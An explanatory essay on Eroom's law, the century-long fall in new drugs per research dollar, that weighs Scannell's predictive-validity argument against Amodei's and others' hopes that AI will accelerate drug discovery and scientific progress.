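# Eroom's law as evidence about AI-accelerated science and takeoff speed

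## Eroom's law and why people cite it about AI

Eroom's law is the observation that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research and development (R&D) spending halved about every nine years from 1950 to about 2010. Jack Scannell, Alex Blanckley, Helen Boldon and Brian Warrington published it in 2012. The name is "Moore" spelled backwards, after Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a computer chip roughly every two years. People now cite Eroom's law in arguments about artificial intelligence because drug research became less productive while its instruments improved at something like the pace of computing. Many of these arguments are about how much science will speed up once machines do a large share of the research.

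### How a drug reaches patients

A modern drug project usually starts with a target, most often a protein that researchers believe plays a part in a disease. They look for molecules that act on it, commonly by high-throughput screening, in which robots test a large library of compounds. Chemists repeatedly design, make and test variants of the "hits" until they have a candidate worth developing. The candidate is then tested in cells and animals. All of this work, up to the first dose in a person, is preclinical research.

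Phase 1 trials test mainly for safety, Phase 2 trials look for first signs of benefit, and Phase 3 trials test for benefit in large groups, usually to support an application to a regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, the geneticist and policy writer Ruxandra Teslo says the early trials are mostly for learning how a drug and a disease behave in the human body, while Phase 3 trials are for confirming that the treatment works. According to Teslo, about 10% of drugs that enter human trials succeed, as do roughly 58% of those that enter Phase 3, which implies that fewer than one in five drug candidates reach Phase 3.

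Developing a drug typically takes 10 to 15 years and costs more than $2 billion, according to Goldman Sachs figures that James Pethokoukis cites in *Must AI cure cancer?*, in his newsletter *Faster, Please!* Companies spend much of that money on molecules that never become drugs. Nearly everything that fails in people presumably worked pretty well in the mice and cell lines that came first, Scannell told the interviewer Pablo Lubroth in 2026 in *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*. Companies therefore rely on expensive human trials to find the problems that cheaper tests missed.

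### Sixty years of halvings

*Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* (2012) covers 1950 to 2010, when the number of new drugs per inflation-adjusted dollar of research spending halved about every nine years. Over 60 years that is about 6.7 halvings, so a dollar of research spending in 1950 contributed about 100 times (2^6.7) as much to the supply of new drugs as a dollar of the same purchasing power in 2010.

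Nearly all of the decline in drugs approved per dollar came from rising spending. Bernard Munos (2009), then at the drug company Eli Lilly, analysed the companies behind the roughly 1,200 new drugs that the FDA had approved since 1950 and found that their output had stayed essentially constant, despite their attempts to raise it. Scannell likewise reports, in his OECD essay *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, that approvals fluctuated between 20 and 30 a year until about 2010. The industry spent something like a hundred times as much to keep finding drugs at the same rate. If the number of approvals holds steady, a research budget that grows by 8% a year in real terms is enough to produce Eroom's law, because it doubles every nine years and so halves the number of drugs per dollar.

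Meanwhile the tools improved enormously. Scannell and his co-authors gave these figures in 2012:

- Combinatorial chemistry, a way of making many related molecules at once, raised the number of drug-like molecules that one chemist could synthesise in a year by perhaps 800 times during the 1980s and 1990s.
- DNA sequencing became more than a billion times faster after the first genome sequences of the 1970s.
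- Working out the three-dimensional structure of a protein by X-ray crystallography took at least a thousand times fewer hours of labour than it had 50 years earlier.
- High-throughput screening cut the cost of testing a library of compounds against a protein target about tenfold from the mid-1990s.

A bottleneck, in which laboratory work got faster but trials did not, cannot fully explain the contrast. If better tools had made early research nearly free and everything else had stayed the same, drugs per dollar would have risen a little and then levelled off. Instead they fell a hundredfold, so other parts of the process must have become worse or more expensive, and by more than the tools improved. Scannell says an explanation should account for both the size of the fall and its progressive nature, so a single shock, such as one new law, would not be enough.

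### The four causes

Scannell and his co-authors proposed four causes in 2012. One, which they called "better than the Beatles", is competition from older drugs. Songwriters would struggle if every new song had to beat the Beatles and the Beatles' records were free. Drug companies face much the same problem because old drugs stay effective after their patents expire, while their prices often fall to around a tenth of the branded price. Generic drugs made up about a third of US prescriptions in 1994 and make up more than 90% now. In the OECD essay, Scannell calls this competition arguably the most important cause because it pushes research out of areas that earlier research served well and into diseases such as advanced Alzheimer's, for which laboratory models are poor.

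The "cautious regulator" is regulators' tendency to tighten safety and evidence requirements after each drug scandal and rarely loosen them. It dates from the Kefauver-Harris Amendment, which the US Congress passed in 1962 after the thalidomide disaster. "Throw money at it" is the habit of adding staff and money to solve problems, which companies could afford as long as returns were high. The "basic research–brute force bias" is the tendency to overestimate how much molecular biology and mass screening improve the odds that a molecule will be safe and effective in people. Clinical success rates stayed flat for about fifty years while those methods spread.

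Scannell told Lubroth that the four explanations for Eroom's law are still broadly right for 1950 to 2010, but he amended all of them except the "better than the Beatles" problem. He might rename the "cautious regulator" problem, because regulators probably reflect what the wider society expects and few people would want to return to 1950, when doctors treated patients as "experimental material". He thinks the habit of spending freely has probably changed now that returns have fallen. He would also describe the brute-force bias differently after a decade of work on predictive validity, the correlation between how drug candidates score in a test and how they perform in patients. He argues that small gains in predictive validity can be worth more than testing many times as many candidates.

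These causes are proposed explanations, and Scannell himself complains that the literature on the decline lists a great many without ranking them properly. The ranking matters for AI because AI would affect some causes more than others. Software that designs better molecules doesn't shrink the stock of cheap generics, and if it succeeds, it eventually adds to that stock. Nor does it, by itself, change how much risk a society will accept from a new medicine. AI affects the brute-force bias most directly, and could help or do harm there depending on whether it improves the tests or only increases the number of candidates.

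### What the measure leaves out

Eroom's law counts new drugs without measuring how much each one improves health. The mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 let billions of people return to normal life, while most new drugs bring marginal gains, but each approval counts the same. Approvals today also differ from those in the 1960s, as Scannell concedes. The decline stopped around 2010, but as approvals picked up, the number of eligible patients per new drug fell, partly because companies had turned to rare diseases. A better measure would count the years of healthy life each drug adds, but nobody can estimate that very precisely, because doctors take years or decades to learn how best to use a drug, and diagnosis, surgery and other treatments change in the meantime.

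Eroom's law measures new drugs per dollar of R&D spending, which combines the number of researchers, their pay, their equipment, and the cost of recruiting patients and following them for years. If trials came to cost ten times as much per candidate, drugs per dollar would fall sharply even if scientists were as inventive as before. A hundredfold fall in drugs per dollar therefore doesn't mean that drugs per researcher fell a hundredfold. This makes the figure hard to apply to AI, which is expected to vastly increase the quantity of research labour.

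The law is also a poor guide to profits. Scannell's data show very good returns on drug R&D from the 1960s to about 2000, through most of the decline, because profits grew along with costs. This partly explains why the trend lasted so long, since investors had little reason to object to it for forty years. In the early 1960s the industry's net income was about twice its research spending; research spending is now larger. Financial measures have also declined since about 2000, and few people in the field dispute that productivity fell. But the hundredfold decline is specific to the number of new drugs approved per inflation-adjusted dollar of R&D.

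### Why the law entered the debate on takeoff speed

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far greater ability and effects on the world. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, which argues against the fastest scenario, describes that scenario as a "hard takeoff", in which a system goes from the capability of one person to that of a whole civilisation in days or hours. In the slowest scenarios, the same change takes decades, and institutions have time to adapt. People who expect a fast takeoff usually have a feedback loop in mind. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, gives the classic version, in which AI designs better AI software, and the more capable AI that results designs better software still. If this loop can accelerate without additional hardware, Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause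 a Software Intelligence Explosion?* calls the result a software intelligence explosion.

Drug research bears on the debate in two ways. New medicine is among the benefits that AI companies promise most often, so the speed of drug development is direct evidence about how soon powerful AI would change ordinary lives. The drug record can only be an analogy for the progress of AI itself, but it is a striking one, because individual research steps sped up by factors of ten, a thousand or a billion while output per dollar fell. Anyone who argues that research as a whole will go ten times faster because AI makes each task ten times faster has to explain why the same reasoning failed in pharmaceuticals.

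### Precedent, problem or diminishing returns

Scannell cites the law by name as a precedent against large gains from AI. In the OECD essay, he expects AI to help in niches, above all in chemistry, but to have only a modest near-term effect on the industry's productivity. He argues that the field has relied on computing for decades, in computational chemistry, bioinformatics and structural biology, and that productivity fell throughout. Century of Bio's *AI Versus Eroom's Law* records his joke for people who announce a revolution, that he finally understands why a drug costs a hundred times more to discover than in 1950: "Our computers have slowed down." He was milder with Lubroth, calling many of the new tools incredibly useful and only the wilder forecasts "preposterous", but he asked why AI should raise the whole industry's productivity when sequencing, crystallography and transgenic animals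 had not.

That is a fair question to ask about a new instrument, but it is a weaker objection to a system that could do a researcher's whole job, because no earlier tool did that.

The sceptical use of Eroom's law has spread well beyond Scannell. On the podcast *Hard Drugs*, Dattani and Jacob Trefethen described two opposed worldviews on AI and medicine. Trefethen used Eroom's law to sum up the doubtful one, which he thought was probably more common among practising scientists. Others reach similar conclusions without mentioning the law. Teslo, for example, argues from the time it takes to recruit patients, satisfy regulators and wait for outcomes.

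Pethokoukis does use the name, and he treats the law as a problem that AI can solve. He writes of "reversing" it, and relies on a Goldman Sachs forecast that AI could lower total development costs by 25 to 30% and shorten the time to market by about three years. Those savings would be valuable but small compared with the trend. Cutting costs by 25 to 30% raises the number of drugs per dollar by a factor of 1.3 to 1.4, which makes up for about four of the sixty years of past decline. Reversing the trend would take something closer to what Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He guesses that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 by acting as a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments and directs them. Amodei doesn't use the term "Eroom's law".

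The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel treats Eroom's law as an example of diminishing returns in general. In *Evolution designed us to die fast; we can change that*, he interviewed Jacob Kimmel of NewLimit, a longevity company in which Patel is an investor. He compared the law to AI scaling laws, where each further gain also takes a much larger input. Scientific American's *Is Science Hitting a Wall?, Part 2* also treats the 2012 paper as relevant to science as a whole. On this reading, the problem isn't specific to drug research, and a field with falling returns can keep producing results as long as its inputs grow fast enough, as the drug industry roughly did for sixty years.

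Scannell's account of the causes is hard to reconcile with diminishing returns, which suggest that good ideas are scarce, as though researchers had picked the easy ones first. He holds that therapeutic ideas are still relatively easy to propose, that the number of possible compounds is practically infinite, and that plenty of drug targets remain unexploited. In his view, new drugs must meet a higher standard than before, and the laboratory models that remain in use have become worse at identifying the few ideas that will work in people. If he is right, a larger supply of ideas would mostly lengthen the queue for human trials.

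## The view that more candidates achieve little without better tests

Scannell expects a longer queue because he sees drug research as a series of decisions. He told Lubroth that much of the writing on the industry's productivity makes it look like a factory, where making and testing more widgets produces more drugs. In practice, a research team has to choose which candidates to drop and which to spend more money on, and almost all the candidates would fail in patients. If the tests behind those choices are poor, extra candidates mostly give the team more chances to choose wrongly.

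In his talk *Predictive validity in drug discovery*, Scannell compares the search for drugs to looking for tiny oases in a vast desert. He says that from the 1980s to the early 2000s, the industry ran around that desert very fast with a bad compass. Everyone in the industry would prefer a better test, but Scannell argues that even a slightly better one is worth far more than most researchers assume.

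### What a slightly better test is worth

Scannell judges a test by its predictive validity, a correlation written r. A test with an r of 1 would rank candidates exactly as patients' results would, and one with an r of 0 would do no better than chance. Scannell, Bosley and colleagues (2022) apply the idea in *Predictive validity in drug discovery* to anything used to score candidates, including cell assays, animal studies and AI models, as well as an experienced scientist's gut feeling and a management committee's deliberations.

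*When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) quantifies this claim. In its model, each candidate has a test score and a true value in patients, and the two have a correlation of r. The company passes candidates that score above a threshold, and a passed candidate succeeds if its true value is high enough. Screening more candidates helps because it lets the company set a higher threshold. For example, to take only the top thousandth, the company has to screen about a thousand candidates for each one it takes. When good candidates were rare, raising r by 0.1 could help as much as screening ten, and sometimes a hundred, times as many candidates. Scannell and Bosley got similar results when they chained several tests together, and often when they used distributions other than the normal.

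The 2022 paper gives an example in which one candidate in a thousand would work in patients, and a company screens 10,000 and picks the best scorer. The pick has about a 5% chance of working if r is 0.4, and about a 10% chance if r is 0.5. To get the same improvement without raising r, the company would have to screen about 40 times as many candidates.

A simpler model shows where these results come from. It is only an illustration, and real screens are messier. Assume that test scores and clinical values are jointly normal with correlation r, and measure both in standard deviations from the average. A candidate that scores s on the test then has an expected clinical value of r × s. The best scorer out of N candidates therefore has an expected clinical value of

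r × E[max of N]

where E[max of N] is the expected highest score among N random draws. Cook (2026), in *Calculating the expected range of normal samples*, gives a formula for the expected gap between the highest and lowest of N draws, and because the normal distribution is symmetric, the expected maximum is half that gap. It grows very slowly. It is about 1.5 for 10 candidates, 2.5 for 100, 3.85 for 10,000 and 4.86 for a million.

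Among 10,000 candidates, the expected top test score is 3.85 standard deviations above average. If the test's correlation with true quality (r) is 0.4, the top scorer's expected quality is 0.4 × 3.85, or 1.54 standard deviations above average. With an r of 0.5, it is 1.93. To reach 1.93 with the weaker test, a company would need to screen about 790,000 candidates, or 79 times as many. Screening ten billion candidates, a million times as many, would raise the expected top score only to 6.45 and the top scorer's expected quality to 2.58. Raising r from 0.4 to 0.67 would give the same result with the original 10,000.

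Because r multiplies the top score, extra candidates also add more clinical value when the test is good. The same millionfold increase adds about 0.26 standard deviations of clinical value at an r of 0.1, and about 2.1 at an r of 0.8. Scannell and Bosley conclude that a company should improve its test first and then speed it up, as long as this doesn't make the test less predictive.

The same arithmetic could explain Eroom's law, since a fall in r from 0.67 to 0.4 would cancel a millionfold increase in the number of candidates tested. Scannell and Bosley suggest that r fell because good tests drop out of use once they have led to good drugs. Laboratory models of stomach acid secretion, for example, led to safe and effective ulcer drugs. Those drugs then became cheap generics, which left companies little reason to use the models again. Tests that fail to find good drugs stay in use, sometimes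 for decades, because the disease remains untreated and researchers have nothing better. The average test in use can therefore become less predictive even if no individual test gets worse.

### Two hundred dyes against ten million compounds

Antibacterial drugs are Scannell's favourite real example. In 1932 Gerhard Domagk at Bayer tested a few hundred dyes and found one that protected mice from streptococcal infection. It led to Prontosil, the first widely useful antibacterial drug. The dye works only after the body converts it to its active form, so tests on bacteria in a dish alone would have rejected it.

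About 65 years later, drug companies used the new bacterial genomes to pick out proteins that bacteria need to survive, and screened huge libraries of compounds against those proteins in isolation. GlaxoSmithKline ran 67 such campaigns, each with up to 500,000 compounds, and found no broad-spectrum candidate worth putting into trials. Scannell and colleagues quote a review that counted more than 125 screens by 34 companies, none of which produced a credible development candidate. They think the main problem was that bacteria have barriers that keep compounds out and pumps that expel them, so a compound could bind well to an isolated protein but never reach it inside a living bacterium. Domagk tested his dyes in mice, so any dye that worked had already got past the barriers and pumps.

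If Domagk's test had an r of 0.8 and the protein screens had an r of 0.2, his best dye out of 200 would be more likely to work than the best of ten million compounds in the later screens. The simple model gives them expected values of about 2.2 and 1.1. But Scannell and colleagues chose those values of r to show what would explain the history, and nobody measured them. They also consider two alternative explanations: that modern libraries held unsuitable compounds, and that modern companies wanted drugs against a broad range of bacteria, which are harder to find. They reply that Domagk's chemistry was even more limited, and that companies found plenty of broad-spectrum antibiotics between the 1940s and 1960s with tests much like his. Their reply is reasonable, though companies in the 1990s also had to find something that the earlier searches had missed.

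### Good drugs passed and bad drugs passed

Companies and investors usually value a drug project by multiplying the eventual reward by the probability of passing each stage and subtracting the expected costs. Mellnik and Scannell (2025) object in *Tripartite models for estimating the value of drug candidates and decision tools* that a probability of passing does not distinguish correct decisions from incorrect ones. If two companies passed the same share of their candidates at every stage, the usual method would value their projects equally, even if one company sent much better drugs into Phase 3.

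The remedy, in the simple form that Scannell gave Lubroth, is to write the chance that a candidate passes as the sum of two terms. The first is the chance that the candidate is good times the test's true-positive rate, and the second is the chance that it is bad times the test's false-positive rate.

If 1,000 candidates have a base rate of 5%, 50 would work in patients and 950 would not. A test with a true-positive rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 20% passes 40 of the good candidates and 190 of the bad ones, so 17% of those that go forward are good. The table shows the effect of changing one of these numbers at a time.

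| Case | Good drugs passed | Bad drugs passed | Share good | Candidates in trials per good drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 40 | 190 | 17% | 5.8 |
| Twice as many candidates tested | 80 | 380 | 17% | 5.8 |
| False-positive rate halved to 10% | 40 | 95 | 30% | 3.4 |
| Base rate doubled to 10% | 80 | 180 | 31% | 3.3 |

Doubling the number of candidates yields twice as many good drugs, but the company has to run twice as many human trials to learn which ones they are. Since trials cost far more than screening, drugs per dollar barely change. The share of good drugs stays at 17% because the pass mark in this example doesn't change. If the company used the extra candidates to raise the pass mark, the share would improve, but only at the slow rate in the earlier model.

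Mellnik and Scannell's full model treats a drug's value as a matter of degree and separates three quantities: the result a trial reports, the result a perfectly precise version of the same trial would report, and the drug's real capacity to succeed. Predictive validity, r, is the correlation between the last two, so a large and careful trial can still be a poor guide if it measures the wrong thing. In one of their examples, a trial passes 39% of candidates regardless of r. Raising r from 0.1 to 0.2 makes a passed drug 18% more likely to earn a good return, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds only 1.5%. Part of the reason is that just over 2% of candidates are good enough, so even a trial that ranks them perfectly can't raise the share of good ones among the 39% it passes above about 6%. A company that already has a good test may gain more by passing fewer candidates than by improving the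 test.

Scannell and colleagues estimate that if everything a company does before human trials had a combined r of 0.7 instead of 0.5, each candidate entering Phase 1 could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars more.

### Four things AI could change

In these models, AI could increase the number of candidates (N), make the tests more predictive (r), raise the base rate, or make a test cheaper or faster.

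Of the four, N is the easiest for AI to raise, since software can propose and score molecules at almost no cost, but on this argument it is also the least valuable. Raising the base rate means starting with better candidates, and in the table doubling it helps as much as halving the false-positive rate. Companies can raise the base rate without AI by choosing their problems carefully. Vertex and Regeneron, for example, favour diseases with strong human genetic evidence, according to a 2025 article in Drug Target Review.

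Making a test cheaper or quicker doesn't change the odds for any single candidate, but it can let a company replace a poor test with a good one it couldn't previously afford. The best test is to give the compound to people and see what happens. Raminderpal Singh and Scannell point out in an earlier Drug Target Review article that researchers found every major class of antidepressants this way. Ethics and cost now rule out most such experiments, so making small, safe human studies much cheaper would be worth more than another large increase in screening.

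Scannell's main worry about AI concerns r. He told Lubroth that some early AI drug companies chose biological tests because they were easy to automate and produced tidy data, and gave too little thought to whether the tests resembled human disease. An AI system trained on such data learns to predict the test results. At best, it simulates an irrelevant cell model very well, and the company can then generate more "wrong answers" per second. In his OECD essay, Scannell adds that better algorithms can't easily solve this problem, because disease models that are bad at identifying good drugs are unlikely to produce the accurate, unbiased data that AI needs for training.

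This is persuasive about errors built into a test, such as the missing cell wall in a protein screen, but less so about random noise. According to Scannell and colleagues, some assays are noisy enough that two runs on the same compounds correlate at less than 0.7. By the standard correction for noise, an assay with a repeat correlation of 0.7 and an r of 0.4 would have an r of about 0.48 if the noise could be removed entirely. Software that learned the real pattern behind thousands of noisy measurements could achieve part of that gain without any new biology, and judging by the models above, even this would be valuable. A laboratory could also achieve it by repeating the assay many times, so AI would mainly save money. Neither approach could raise r above 0.48, because the remaining error comes from differences between the assay and a patient.

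Scannell grants that testing more candidates helps a lot once the tests are good. He told Lubroth that the best thing is "quality plus quantity", and he is enthusiastic about companies that work hard on a realistic test and then use AI to run it at scale. He mentioned Noetik, which he believes starts from human data, and Axiom, which predicts toxicity, though he was judging both from outside. He also praised three companies he advises.

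Hepatitis C shows what a good test and many candidates can achieve together. The virus grew so badly in cultured cells that researchers could hardly tell new viral material from what they had put in, and for about a decade after its discovery they had no practical way to test drugs against it. They then built "replicons", cut-down viral genomes that copy themselves reliably inside cells. Replicons gave a clear signal and kept enough of the relevant biology to predict what would work in patients. Companies could then usefully screen large numbers of compounds, and the drugs that resulted cure the disease quickly.

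### Why better tests are scarce

Even if small gains in r are worth so much, companies don't compete fiercely for them, partly because they can hardly ever measure r. Measuring it properly would require giving patients a representative sample of all the candidates, including those that failed the test. Companies try only a tiny fraction of candidates in people, almost always ones that scored well. Results arrive years or decades later, and many projects end for reasons unrelated to the test.

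The differences that matter are also hard to detect statistically. Scannell and colleagues say that distinguishing an r of 0.5 from an r of 0.7 with confidence would take samples in the hundreds. Distinguishing 0.4 from 0.5 at the usual standards of evidence would take about a thousand drugs for each test, and there are only about a thousand approved drug molecules. Running the same drugs through both tests would require fewer, but the sample would still have to include drugs that failed.

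Researchers can measure r roughly in areas, such as liver toxicity, where they already know the effects of many drugs in people. In his talk, Scannell showed that the best laboratory test available around 2017 correlated only weakly with the known danger of a set of drugs. Any simple cut-off would have rejected many fairly safe drugs and passed some very toxic ones.

Experts can often judge a test by comparing it with the disease, without calculating how well its results correlate with those in patients. By 2007 at least 883 drugs had shown some benefit in animal models of stroke, and 97 of these had gone into human trials, but only aspirin and the clot-dissolving drug alteplase clearly worked. Researchers typically gave one failed drug, tirilazad, to animals ten minutes after the stroke, but patients in the human trials typically got it after five hours. Yet a review of the briefing documents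 for 28 compounds entering Phase 1 found that fewer than a third contained any justification of the animal model, and none compared it with the alternatives.

Incentives also discourage companies from developing better tests. A company can patent a molecule, but much of the value of a better test goes to its competitors. Oncology researchers told Scannell that they knew their models were poor, but that once they published early trial results, rivals would learn the target and make their own drugs against it without having paid for a better model. Investors seem to expect more profit from drugs than from testing. In March 2022 the ten largest contract research organisations, which sell testing services, were together worth about 7.5% as much as the ten largest drug companies. Mellnik and Scannell add that the standard valuation method has no input for the quality of a decision, so even an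 investor who wanted to pay for better tests would struggle to work out how much to pay.

Company scientists have reason to keep quiet about a bad model, since admitting the problem might get their own programme cut. Academics could test the models instead, but checking whether a mouse model responds to known drugs as patients do is slow and dull. Scannell takes what he calls a cynical view, that an exciting false positive helps an academic career more than a boring true negative. In the OECD essay he describes the result in cancer research, where about 1,500 compounds were in human trials in 2018 on the basis of models that nearly everyone involved thought inadequate.

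Better tests may still be possible. If weak incentives are a large part of the problem, a government or an AI company that didn't need to recover its costs from each new test might make progress quite quickly. Scannell and colleagues themselves suggest that drug companies should jointly fund better tests.

### Problems with the argument

The historical claim is hard to test because r is so hard to measure. Scannell and Bosley complain that people who blame the decline on a shortage of "low-hanging fruit" risk arguing in a circle, since they infer that the easy drugs are gone from how hard it has become to find new ones. Their own hypothesis runs a similar risk. For most diseases, the main evidence that the tests have a low r is that drugs passed them and later failed, but those failures are also what the low r is supposed to explain. The antibacterial screens and the stroke studies are more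 helpful because researchers can point to a specific mismatch between test and patient. These cases show that poor tests can waste a great deal of screening, but not how much of the hundredfold decline came from falling validity.

The models also treat r as a fixed property of a test, but it may fall when chemists optimise hard against that test. Screening picks the best scorer from existing molecules, whereas optimisation produces new molecules because they score well, including some whose high scores come from features that do nothing for patients. Scannell told Lubroth that this happened in the early days of target-based discovery, when companies first made compounds that bound very tightly to a target and found they were hopeless in other respects only when it was too late to fix them. Shaywitz (2026), in *Useful Fictions or Distorting Frames*, likewise warns that tight binding can make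 researchers confident too early, because it may not predict what a drug does in a whole organism.

Chemists who worked on ulcer drugs in the early 1970s avoided some of this by optimising partly in live animals, where they could measure stomach acid, side effects and the drug's path through the body together. Each round was slow and covered few compounds, but a molecule couldn't do well on one measure alone.

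Over-optimisation strengthens the case against relying on quantity. The simple model assumes that clinical value rises in a straight line with the test score, even at 6.45 standard deviations above average, where nobody has any data. If the line flattens or turns down, ten billion candidates are worth even less than the model implies. Over-optimisation also weakens the case for treating r as fixed once a company has measured it. Mellnik and Scannell note that two companies using the same test can have different true- and false-positive rates because they feed it different candidates. A test that worked well on drugs from the 1990s may work badly on molecules that an AI system designed to pass it.

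For AI, the most important gap in the argument is that it barely covers better-designed candidates. Scannell and Bosley acknowledge that the starting mix of good and bad candidates matters, but set it aside because other researchers have written about it at length. That was a sensible limit for a paper about tests, but AI companies mostly promise to design better molecules, and a model that draws N candidates at random from a fixed pool can't represent that. If better design raised the average candidate by about 0.4 standard deviations, the top-scoring candidate out of 10,000 would improve by as much as it does when r rises from 0.4 to 0.5.

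Designing better candidates still depends partly on good tests, because a designer needs to know what makes a drug work in patients, and much of that knowledge comes from the same cells and animals used to test candidates. How much this matters depends on the property. Chemists have plenty of reliable data on whether a molecule will dissolve or bind to a given protein, so AI can probably soon raise the share of candidates that do. They have far less data on whether acting on that protein will help someone with advanced Alzheimer's disease.

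## The view that abundant intelligence will produce better tests and tools

Scannell worries that AI will learn from poor tests. Amodei has a similar complaint about biological data but is much more hopeful. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he writes that biologists are limited more by the quality of their data than by the quantity, because it is very hard to isolate one biological effect from thousands of others. Even the protein data he collected as a researcher were noisy and didn't record which type of cell each protein came from. Many biologists conclude that AI can do little for them, since even a brilliant analysis can't make up for bad data. Amodei thinks they are wrong to picture AI only as a tool for analyzing data.

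He has in mind a future system, "powerful AI", that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner and runs in enough copies to form a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". It would act as a virtual biologist, running experiments by controlling laboratory robots or by telling people what to do, as a professor directs graduate students. It would also invent new measurement methods.

Scannell argues that companies should improve their tests before speeding them up, and Amodei in effect predicts that AI will do this. He thinks it may develop cell and animal models, or even simulations, that predict more accurately how people will respond. That would raise predictive validity, not just the number of candidates. The two largely agree on what would help, but Amodei thinks the obstacle is a shortage of talent in biology, while Scannell mostly blames weak incentives and the years it takes to learn whether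 a test was right.

### Ten major discoveries a year

To estimate how much a virtual biologist would speed up biology, Amodei asks about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much more a field would achieve with more or better thinking. A laboratory that is waiting for its mice to breed, for example, may gain little from a cleverer director. He rejects both the idea that AI could transform biology in days, since cells and animals take time to grow, and the idea that it would add very little. He expects the need for experiments and data to limit AI at first, and AI to find ways around these limits over time, for instance by learning from cells in a dish what used to require live animals.

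His case for high returns rests on tools. He estimates that biologists make about one major discovery a year, often a technique for measuring living systems or changing them precisely, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR. He thinks these discoveries arguably drive more than half of all progress in biology. He also thinks that with many more talented, creative researchers, they could come at least ten times as often.

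He has three reasons for thinking that such discoveries depend on skill. A tiny number of researchers make them, often the same people repeatedly, which would be odd if they came from luck or from running many experiments. Researchers could often have made them years earlier. And successful projects tend to be scrappy ones that nobody expected much from, so money can't have been the main cause. He adds that many of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so AI systems could work on them in parallel.

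These are a former biologist's impressions, and each has another possible explanation. People who have already made one big discovery also have better laboratories, students and funding than their rivals. Most scrappy projects that failed are forgotten, so the survivors make scrappiness look more productive than it is. The CRISPR example is also weaker than it seems, because much of the delay was spent waiting for evidence. Amodei says that biologists knew about this part of the bacterial immune system from the 1980s and took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes. They noticed the odd repeated DNA in 1987, but no experiment showed that it belonged to an immune system until 2007, and gene editing followed about five years later. His other example, the long neglect of the research behind mRNA vaccines, reflects badly on funders. Cleverer researchers wouldn't have changed that by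 themselves, though cheap AI researchers might need less of the funders' support.

A tenfold increase in tool discoveries would produce Amodei's 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years only if everything else sped up as well. Assume that tool discoveries drive half of progress and the rest continues at its old pace. If the two halves add together, progress is 5.5 times as fast (0.5 × 10 + 0.5). If each advance takes as long to apply as to discover, and only discovery gets faster, progress is 1.8 times as fast (1 ÷ (0.05 + 0.5)). Amodei argues that the rest of biology and medicine mostly follows from the tools, and his virtual biologist would also do the follow-up work.

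He doubts that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in one year, because some discoveries depend on earlier ones and researchers have to repeat experiments a certain number of times to learn things that nobody can deduce. A hundredfold speed-up would require many animal studies and newly designed instruments to work the first time. Yet he is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, which is at least as fast on average. He seems to be thinking of a fixed delay, which matters less over a longer period, rather than a maximum speed.

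Amodei doesn't name Eroom's law, but he comes closest to discussing it when he grants that the mathematicians, computer scientists and physicists who moved into biology over the past 30 years haven't had the transformative impact people hoped for. But in a footnote about human lifespan, he is willing to trust a long statistical trend and assume that science would find a way to continue it. Eroom's law was an equally steady trend, and someone reasoning this way in 2010 would have predicted decades of further decline just as the decline stopped.

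### Choosing what to target

Kimmel, the longevity researcher, told Patel that most of the risk in a drug project lies in choosing the target, and that making a molecule to hit it is usually easier. He thinks that ten very good drug developers, asked to list every target they are sure would help patients if someone could make a molecule for it, would fill no more than a page. He also points out that researchers can engineer an animal so that almost any group of genes turns on or off in whichever cells they choose, without a drug. If making molecules were the main obstacle, researchers should be able to treat most diseases in animals this way, but for the majority of diseases there are few such examples.

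This would help explain why drug companies don't improve much with practice. A company that has made one antibody can make the next one faster, but it doesn't know any better which protein matters in the next disease. Greka (2026), in *Building the Drug Discovery Engine of the Future with AI-Empowered Nodal Biology*, likewise treats the difficulty of identifying targets as the constraint on drug development. In *The Anti-Scaling Law in Biology*, liangchang points to two well-known exceptions, KRAS (a gene that drives many cancers) and PCSK9 (a protein that affects cholesterol). Both targets were widely known, and the hard part was decades of biology and failed chemistry. Both would presumably have been on Kimmel's single page, so they don't refute him, but they show that a good target can still take a very long time to become a drug.

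Kimmel's remedy is a "virtual cell". In the version he describes, researchers turn particular genes on or off in a great many cells and record which genes each cell uses afterwards. They then train a model to predict how a cell will respond, given its starting state and the genes they changed. Humans have about 20,000 genes, and cells often change many of them at once, so no laboratory could test all the combinations. With a good enough model, researchers could search the combinations on a computer for those that move a diseased cell towards a healthy state.

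The same model could serve many diseases, because researchers would only have to specify a different end state for each. Each experiment would also slightly improve the model's next predictions, giving drug research the compounding returns that Kimmel thinks it has always lacked. Better targets would raise the base rate discussed earlier, which can help as much as a better test.

### How well virtual cells work

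Until recently, virtual cells struggled to outperform very simple methods. *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) compared seven deep-learning models with deliberately crude methods at predicting the effects of altering one or two genes, and none did better. *VCBench* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) still found no consistent advantage for complex models. In its tests on pairs of altered genes, every model identified fewer than a fifth of the 50 most affected genes, even when its training data included other experiments on both altered genes.

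The newest results are better. *Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma* (Wang, Mahmoudieh et al., December 2026) presents a Google DeepMind model trained on more than 564 million single-cell profiles. On the paper's main measure, the model recovered 49% of the achievable signal, compared with 33% for a method that just predicts the average response. The researchers also used it to screen 15,000 compounds for ones that would make thyroid cancer cells display more of a marker that engineered immune cells attack. Laboratory tests found compounds that did this and helped the immune cells kill the cancer cells, though the effect varied between cell lines.

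A virtual cell would be most valuable for cells that are hard to experiment on. Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026), which announced an annual contest for these models, gives the examples of rare cell types and diseased cells that change when researchers grow them in a dish. If a model could use results from convenient cell lines to predict how the cells that matter in a disease would respond, it might be a better test than the cell lines themselves.

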